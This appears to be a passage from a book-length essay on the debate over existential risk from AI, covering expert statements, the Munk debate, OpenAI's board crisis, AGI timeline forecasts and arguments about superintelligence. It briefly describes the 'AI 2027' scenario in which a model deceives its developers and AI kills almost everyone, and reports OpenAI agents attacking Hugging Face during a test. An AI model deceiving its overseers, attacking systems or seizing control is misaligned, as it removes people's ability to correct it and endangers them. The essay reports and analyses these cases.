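Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was harder to dismiss. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton, aged 75, had resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. Now he said that part of him regretted his life's work. He added that Google had behaved responsibly.

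Hinton had believed that machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people. He changed his mind partly because of how digital systems learn. A thousand copies of a network can each train on different data and then share what they have learned by combining their numerical settings, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He had long assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better, but he began to suspect that computers already had a better way of learning than brains do.

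Geoffrey Hinton's worries ranged from fake images and lost jobs to machines that take control, and he knew of few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. But he proposed no programme for dealing with these risks. He told CNN that he hadn't signed the pause letter because the Chinese would continue if Americans stopped. He mainly wanted companies and governments to put far more effort into safety.

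Specialists in deep learning had found reasons to dismiss Russell and Bostrom, but they could hardly accuse Hinton of misunderstanding neural networks. Many journalists and politicians had been waiting for someone of his standing before they took the subject seriously. His expertise did not make his forecast right, however, because knowing how to build a technology is a limited guide to its effects on society.

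### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because people who disagreed about causes and remedies could all sign it.

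The first signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI included Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three leading laboratories, also signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter. This is probably largely because a pause would have stopped them from training their next models, while the statement committed them to nothing. Still, they had now publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, which the letter signed by the profession's leaders in 2015 had left out.

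Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and the White House said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Journalists asked why executives who feared extinction kept building the technology. Some suspected that the executives wanted publicity, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, or that they wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told people who preferred to talk about bias and misinformation that societies can manage several risks at once.

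An article excerpted by OODA Loop said that public discussion had moved within six months from chatbots that write sea shanties to AI that could wipe out humanity. In it, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, explained the change by saying that "ghost stories are contagious". Fear does spread that way, but contagion explains the public's alarm better than Hinton's or Bengio's. Both had studied these systems for decades and had professional reasons to think well of them.

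### Two Turing laureates against the third

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not sign the statement. He answered that it was premature to discuss how to make a superhuman AI safe until someone had a basic design for one as clever as a dog. That June he compared it to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, years before anyone had flown one. In his view, engineers make a technology safe while they develop it, by building early versions and fixing what goes wrong.

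He believed machines would eventually surpass people. But he thought language models lacked a working picture of the physical world and the ability to plan, so researchers would need a different design, which he thought they could give goals and guardrails that kept it obedient. He still saw no link between intelligence and the wish to dominate, and he liked to point out that the cleverest people are seldom in charge. If a criminal built a dangerous AI, he expected people with more resources to have a more powerful one to stop it.

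Bengio and Hinton replied, much as Russell had with his coffee robot, that a machine can be dangerous without any wish to dominate. They also objected that the jet engine comparison works only if someone survives the first serious accident and can learn from it. Bengio had also sharply shortened his forecast for human-level AI, to between 5 and 20 years, and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. The three laureates knew the same technology and drew opposite conclusions, so technical knowledge alone cannot settle the dispute. Much of the disagreement was about how careful the designers of future systems would be, including the least careful ones.

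People's opinions partly matched their interests. LeCun's position suited his employer, Meta, which gave its Llama models away to outside developers. A rule that treated powerful models as potential weapons would have threatened that strategy. Hinton, by contrast, had just given up his post. But LeCun had held much the same views in 2019, when Meta had no such strategy to defend.

### The Munk debate

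On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Tegmark asked his opponents how likely they thought a catastrophe was. LeCun thought it about as likely as an asteroid destroying humanity, and Mitchell considered the risk negligible, but their reasons differed. LeCun expected superhuman machines and trusted engineers to keep them docile. Mitchell thought machines would remain below human level for a long time, described the fear as ungrounded speculation, and suggested that a truly intelligent system would understand what people really wanted. Bengio had changed his mind about when machines might reach human level after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also stressed that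 malicious people could use a powerful AI even if it never developed aims of its own.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic vote failed at the end, so the organisers collected second votes by email, and an unknown number of people answered. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which makes the final vote about 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives a four-point swing, and an early count put support for the motion at 61%.

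Munk Debates (2023) also included the claim that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show this, because people may have moved in both directions. The swing also depends on the size of the starting majority. If a tenth of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, a net loss of 3.4, even though both teams had been equally persuasive. The debate is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics argued better. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still accepted the motion, though people who buy tickets to such an event are hardly typical of the public.

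### The accelerationists answer

Effective accelerationism had begun in 2022 as a half-joking movement on Twitter, and its name made fun of effective altruism. Its leading voice posted as Beff Jezos until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was founding a chip company. He and his allies drew on a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They saw life, intelligence and free markets as stages in this process, and thought people should help it along. In an early statement of their principles, they said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Critics took this to mean that e/acc could accept the end of humanity as long as some form of intelligence kept spreading. Most people who put "e/acc" after their names online probably did not hold this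 view. They liked building things, expected AI to make people richer and healthier, and were tired of warnings that it might kill them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had co-written one of the first popular web browsers, gave the movement money and respectability. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023 listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress, and named Beff Jezos among its patron saints. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. Admirers in Silicon Valley shared the manifesto as an overdue defence of technology, while others saw it as an AI investor's demand that nobody regulate AI companies.

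Andreessen's claim that delaying AI amounts to murder holds only if the danger from AI is tiny or a delay would do little to reduce it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would end all death, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. Andreessen believed the danger was close to nil because he regarded AI as a tool with no will of its own, but the size of the danger was the point in dispute.

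### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

A month after the manifesto, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

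Commentators quickly described Altman's removal as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, and they had some evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for it, led work on controlling superintelligence. Two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had annoyed Altman by co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman had once joked to Beff Jezos that nobody could out-accelerate him. The interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had recently argued for slowing AI down. Rumours also spread of an alarming breakthrough called Q*.

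Shear denied within days that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI, which had obvious reasons to want the matter closed, reported that the law firm WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust and had ruled out product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as reasons for Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2024) noted that the lawyers judged that the board had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that OpenAI published only a summary of their findings.

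That May, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. She and McCauley argued in the Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves. The new directors replied in the same magazine that the review had found no concerns about the pace of AI behind the dismissal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

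More evidence emerged under oath in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Calcalist reports that he also accused Altman of setting executives against one another, which he thought would hinder any grand goal, including the safe development of AGI. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, recalled Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner told the court that the board's decision had "no one single cause" and that it had acted on a pattern involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according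 to Fortune (2026).

Altman disputed this, speaking of misunderstandings and denying that he tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had been honest.

The directors dismissed Altman because they did not believe what he told them, so the common reading is mostly wrong about their motive. Murati, whose complaints supported their case, had run the launch of ChatGPT. Fear of AGI mattered less directly. OpenAI had given its board power over the company because the founders thought AGI might be dangerous, and directors can't use that power properly if they can't trust the chief executive's account of safety procedures. The employees' threats don't show that they were accelerationists either, since many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that Altman's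 removal had put in doubt. Sutskever, who also signed their letter, testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

The mistaken reading still led accelerationists to celebrate Altman's return as a victory and many investors to conclude that directors with doomer sympathies were a business risk.

### A cooler dispute, and an insult

The panic subsided in 2024. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots for homework and office work, and no catastrophe followed. Hinton won a Nobel Prize that October and used the occasion to repeat his warning, which made the news for a few days. Several safety researchers left OpenAI, but their departures caused less uproar than Coxon's did in 2026.

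"Doomer" also became a political insult. In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill used it against people who wanted large developers to test their models. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, applied it to much of the movement for regulation. In August 2025 Sacks said that doomers had predicted one laboratory's AI would improve itself and leave the others behind, and that they were wrong because several companies had models of similar ability. His observation was fair, but it came too early to refute the doomers, since few had expected one AI to pull so far ahead by then, and many feared a close race between companies more than a single winner.

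The prediction Sacks had in mind resembled "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project had published in April. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and useful to programmers by 2026. In early 2027 a fictional American company has an AI that outperforms its best programmers, and runs about 200,000 copies of it to speed up research. The systems improve over the following months until the company's own scientists can barely follow the work. The scientists then find evidence that their latest model is deceiving them, while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending the company continues anyway, and AI eventually kills almost everyone with the biological weapons described earlier. In the other it returns to a model that people can monitor, and humanity survives under the influence of a small group of officials and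 executives.

Many readers found the forecast's month-by-month detail gripping, and J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said he had read it. Critics objected that the detail made a guess seem like knowledge. One critic who examined the mathematics found that the forecasters' preferred growth curve produced an early date under almost any assumption about current systems. The forecasters accepted part of the criticism and pushed back their expected dates later that year.

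Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that building a superintelligence would have only one outcome, human extinction. They compare training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception and zero-calorie sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence would likewise develop strange desires that only loosely match its training, and would have no use for people. They propose a treaty requiring international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. The book became a bestseller and won praise from Stephen Fry and the economist Ben Bernanke, but New Scientist's reviewer rejected its thesis outright. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who takes the danger seriously, was disappointed by the book. He thought it relied too heavily on the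 comparison with evolution, because developers, unlike evolution, can test and correct a model at every step.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacks both works. Sixty years after Good, he writes, nobody has observed an AI that keeps improving itself without human direction, and the major advances of 2023 to 2025 all came from human researchers. He adds that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He argues that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from the power of a few companies and from a financial bubble.

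El Louadi's point about self-improvement was persuasive in November 2025, but neither work placed the decisive change that early, and evidence from 2025 cannot refute a scenario about 2027. The test scores are weaker evidence because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, regardless of how their abilities were changing. He also says both works present disaster as nearly certain, but only the book does, since the scenario has two endings.

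### The statements of 2025

Two campaigns that autumn responded to the worry by calling for prohibitions. On 22 September, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for "red lines" at the United Nations. About 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on uses and behaviours of AI that no country should permit. They suggested candidates, such as mass surveillance and the design of biological weapons, but left the choice to governments.

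The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October, called for a ban only on superintelligence, to last until both scientists and the public were satisfied. The institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but this ban had no end date. The statement also attracted far more signatures, 134,015 by the institute's later count. The heads of the main American laboratories did not sign it, but Hinton, who had declined to sign the pause letter, did. Other signatories included Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, a leading figure in Trump's populist movement.

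Bannon and Rice agreed about very little else, so having both on the list made it harder to dismiss the fear as a preoccupation of one Californian subculture. The list also brought the institute into conflict with the White House's policy of building AI faster than China. Opponents asked how scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build one, and who would enforce the ban. Supporters answered that regulators already require drug companies to produce evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, although the comparison is imperfect because drug companies can first test a medicine on a few volunteers.

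## Is AGI too far off to worry about?

A pause in AI training or a ban on superintelligence makes little sense if AGI is a century away, and for years many AI researchers thought it was at least several decades off. In the strongest version of their argument, they accepted that AGI was possible and might even be dangerous. But they said nobody knew how it would work, so early attempts to make it safe would probably solve the wrong problem. They also said the alarm itself did harm, because it turned voters and legislators against useful software over a danger that people alive today might never face.

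### Mars, a poll and a Frisbee

People often quote Andrew Ng's comparison of fearing evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but leave out his reasons. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he saw no realistic path from the software people were then writing to software that turns evil, and that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed to translation programs, which had been trained on nearly everything available in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on anything so distant, and he worried more about jobs. By December he was using Alpha Centauri instead of Mars in the comparison, according to the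 Future of Life Institute. In March 2016 he told an audience that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

Oren Etzioni put the danger closer than Ng did. According to Inverse, he thought malevolent AI was reasonable to discuss on a scale of 50 or 100 years but not urgent, since the AI of the day routinely failed science tests for 13-year-olds. In March 2016, he had the main American association of AI researchers ask 193 of its fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw a threat. But "more than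 25 years" includes both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who, like Ng, was thinking in centuries.

Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks also sat on the Stanford panel that found no imminent threat that September. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". They gave no argument that such robots were probably impossible, and Brooks, who had gone into the field hoping to build AGI, did not believe that AGI was impossible.

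A year later, Brooks (2017) gave the sceptics their best arguments in an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. One is to infer competence from performance. If a woman says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, her listeners assume she also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge, but people who heard about the caption assumed the program had it too.

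Brooks also distrusted predictions based on exponential growth. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate, the 2017 model would have had about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year had 256, because once a device could hold all of a customer's music, few people wanted to pay for more. Brooks saw even less reason to expect exponential progress in AI. Deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed, nobody had predicted when it would, and there was no law for predicting when the next such advance would come.

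Melanie Mitchell, who argued against the motion in the Munk debate, noted that since the 1950s AI has gone through "springs" of confident prediction and heavy investment, followed by "winters" of disappointment and cuts. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed this partly on four fallacies, the first of which is that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Loose language encourages this mistake. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she pointed out that once people call it "reading" when a program extracts facts from a text, they easily assume that the program does what human readers do.

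### A date and a deadline

Stuart Russell accepts that AGI may be far off but argues that preparation may still need to start early. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could be sure how long preparation would take. The right time to start depends on both the arrival date and the preparation time, and sceptics of AGI risk had mostly discussed the arrival date. Russell makes a similar point with aliens in his book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, they email humanity to say they will land in 30 to 50 years, and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

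Russell had already made this point against Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written with Allan Dafoe. They said that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was near, and that Etzioni had not asked his poll respondents whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change. They noted that the same figures would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. His main reply to their arguments was that claims about risk should rest on data, and that time would tell.

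Starting work on AGI safety now can be worthwhile even if AGI is probably more than 30 years away. Suppose that making AGI safe takes 20 years regardless of funding, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Suppose also that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a 30% chance within 30 and a 50% chance within 40. If the work starts now, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before it is finished. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 30%. If AGI that arrives before the work is finished has even a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, waiting ten years adds one percentage point to the risk (20 points × 5%). Most people would think avoiding that added risk was worth the salaries of a few thousand researchers.

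If AGI certainly cannot arrive for 100 years, and preparation still takes 20, researchers can start in 60 years and finish with 20 to spare. They will also have better tools and a clearer idea of the problem. Starting today would gain nothing, and the money could go to malaria nets instead. Ng's Mars comparison describes this case, and if he was right that AGI is centuries away, he was right that the work can wait. But the delay is safe only because AGI is certain not to come early. A forecaster who expects AGI in 100 years but allows a real chance of it within 30 is back in the first case.

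The asteroid comparison is weaker against Ng's other point, that researchers can't usefully prepare for a machine whose design they don't know. An astronomer knows what an asteroid is and can calculate the push that would deflect it. If nothing researchers learn in the next ten years applies to the machine that is eventually built, a ten-year head start is useless, however soon that machine arrives. The off-switch game and the cleaning-robot examples of 2016 answer this in part, because they concern any system that optimises an objective, whatever its design. Large language models have since weakened Ng's point further, because researchers can now test for deception in systems that several companies hope to develop into AGI. The results should carry over if the companies are right that language models can lead to AGI, but may not if LeCun is right that they won't.

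Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out the medical errors and car accidents AI might prevent. Dafoe and Russell replied that this was like criticizing an engineer who studies meltdowns for forgetting about cheap electricity. Russell later added that disasters had done great damage to nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. But his example also partly supports Etzioni, because excessive fear of a technology can lead to deaths too. Germany gave up nuclear power after an accident in Japan whose radiation killed very few people, if any, and it burned more coal as a result.

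### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued that people won't notice when AGI is close, which undermines any plan to wait until then to start work. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People don't want to look panicky, so each person glances at the others, sees them looking calm, and stays put. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but people obey it because it lets them leave without embarrassment. He expected nothing similar for AGI, and thought somebody could plausibly explain away each advance.

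Yudkowsky didn't think experts would do much better at predicting when AGI would arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Dafoe and Russell add the example of Lord Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers who put AGI decades away were reporting how hard their own work felt with the tools they had at the time.

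These examples are selective, and other technologies have taken much longer than experts predicted. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Physicists have been expecting practical fusion power since before then. Yudkowsky conceded that people who said "fifty years" had sometimes been right. But he argued that not knowing how to build something feels much the same fifty years before it is built as it does two years before, so the feeling cannot be used to predict the date.

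He also described a conference at which a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60% on the schemas, and within months one reached about 70%. The forecast was right for the two years it covered, though programs passed 90% in 2019. It was a respectable forecast, but it did not support confident claims about the next fifty years.

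### How the forecasts have fared

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The middle estimate in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was an even chance by about 2061. Grace's team instead asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, and their answers came to about 2138. Yudkowsky took the 77-year gap as proof that the respondents were guessing. A reader of his essay suggested a milder explanation, that the second group had first dated a series of particular jobs and then felt obliged to place "all jobs" well after them, which would also make the exact years unreliable.

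The direction of change is more informative. In 2016 researchers thought human-level AI was 45 years away. In 2022 they still gave a date of about 2060, but a year later, after ChatGPT, their date was 2047. In the survey published in September 2026 it is 2042, only 16 years away. They may have overreacted to an impressive product, and a newer forecast isn't necessarily a better one. But a good forecaster should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier. These researchers have kept moving theirs earlier, which suggests that they were too slow to respond to the evidence.

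AI can now also do many of the things that sceptics cited as hard. A program from Etzioni's institute passed the eighth-grade science test in 2019. Any current chatbot that accepts images can answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its AI wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted that May.

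AI systems have made large gains on harder tests in the past two years. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That month, the best AI solved about 5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions from Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. When it released a new series in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

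Etzioni later proposed something like a fire alarm himself. According to a reader's notes, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he said certain achievements should worry people, as dying canaries once warned miners. These included AI doctors, fully self-driving cars, programs that set their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He thought the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation, would be passed too late to serve as a warning. AI systems passed the Winograd schemas long ago. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, with people on call to help them remotely. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that after five-minute chats judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Few researchers concluded that AGI had arrived. Most decided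 that a five-minute Turing test was easier than it had seemed. They may well be correct, but Yudkowsky had predicted that people would respond to warning signs this way.

The alarmed side also has a poor forecasting record. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), recalls that in 1999 the young Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology no later than 2010. Two years later, Yudkowsky thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed human ability by around 2008 or 2010. Musk wrote in 2014 that AI might do something "seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists, though Hinton said in 2016, long before he became alarmed, that hospitals should stop training them because AI would do the job better within five years, or perhaps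 ten.

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction whose date has passed must have failed. But people can check predictions of AGI or nanotechnology whether or not they come true, and the misses are good reason to discount anyone who confidently names a year. They weaken the case for early preparation less, because it needs only a modest chance that AGI comes early, though each miss makes people less willing to listen to that case.

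### The case for long timelines in 2026

In September 2026 LeCun was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has a stake in being right, because he left Meta to found a company that builds AI on a different design, but he held this view before he founded it. If he is right, some of the recent progress won't lead anywhere near AGI. AGI could still be close, though, because his design or another might work sooner than expected.

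In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027. He thought few people would still publicly disagree, now that Sutskever and Richard Sutton, another eminent researcher, had also voiced concerns. By his own count, 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 had come true. But his forecast is cautious, since even someone who expects AGI in 2030 could accept it.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. He finds that he was slightly too optimistic overall. He still doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, or one that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) explains why he thinks others go wrong. He argues that a research idea takes ten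 to twenty years, and often much longer, to work well in a laboratory. Software then usually takes another twenty years to spread, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use.

His record is strongest on machines that have to move about in the world. He was luckier on AI itself. He predicted that something new "beyond deep learning" would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, although they are deep-learning systems. More importantly, slow adoption mainly reassures people who fear for their jobs. People who fear losing control of AI worry about what a system can do once it exists, even if no factory has installed it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

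Mitchell's doubt about narrow tasks now applies to the benchmarks, and some evidence supports it. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, and models had seen some of the test's problems during training, so scores could be too low or too high. Astra's score on the ARC puzzles rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In a test closer to real work, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are limited evidence,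 but they suggest that a system can excel at problems with known answers and still do poor research.

Still, benchmarks are better evidence than these criticisms suggest. Sceptics once cited failures on such tests as proof that AGI was far off, so they can't dismiss the tests altogether now that machines pass them. The sensible conclusion is that AI is far more capable than the sceptics of 2016 expected, and that nobody knows how much of general intelligence the tests leave out.

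The most careful long-range forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other questions, say 2047. By the survey's strict definition, AGI must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. If preparation takes 20 years, researchers who start today will finish in 2046, just before both dates.

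## Would AGI be as dangerous as claimed?

Some critics think AGI is close, or already here, and still don't fear extinction. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like AGI. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he sees the danger as comparable to hostile aliens landing tomorrow, which he can't rule out but doesn't worry about. He thinks the fear comes mainly from science fiction. His view doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Kaplan and critics like him dispute claims about what a very capable machine could do, what it would try to do, and whether people could stop it.

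### Can intelligence keep growing?

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined, but set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He complained that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, a machine might never become superior at everything it would need to take control.

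Alexander replied with his own letter. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the improvement continues, some later model will surpass people. He admits that AI is better at some things than others, but he expects a system that keeps improving to beat people eventually even at what it does worst. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists have found a similar common factor in people and even in rats. Alexander also recalls a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argued that no machine can ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

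Pinker's record on language models counts against him. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, he doubted that larger versions would overcome such failures, but they soon did. According to IT Home, a Chinese news site relaying a report by The Decoder, he now concedes that he underestimated these models.

Alexander answers Pinker's point about experiments less well than his point about a single quantity. Suppose a research project takes 20 months, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would finish in just over 10 months, only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up only one of the 20 months, the same machine would finish in about five weeks, nearly 17 times as fast. Pinker's objection about experiments is therefore strongest against scenarios that depend on new biology or nanotechnology, and weakest against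 cyberattacks, because a program can try an attack and see the result within seconds.

Gary Marcus makes the related complaint that most of the AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they expect it to start. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses this complaint. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes his argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Doomers can reply that a machine needs only to plan and persuade better than its opponents, not to know everything, and that it could run many experiments at once or talk people into running them. A useful test would be to give AI systems and human specialists the same unfamiliar laboratory problem and count the experiments each needs. If the machines need almost as many as the people, Pinker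 is right about the limit.

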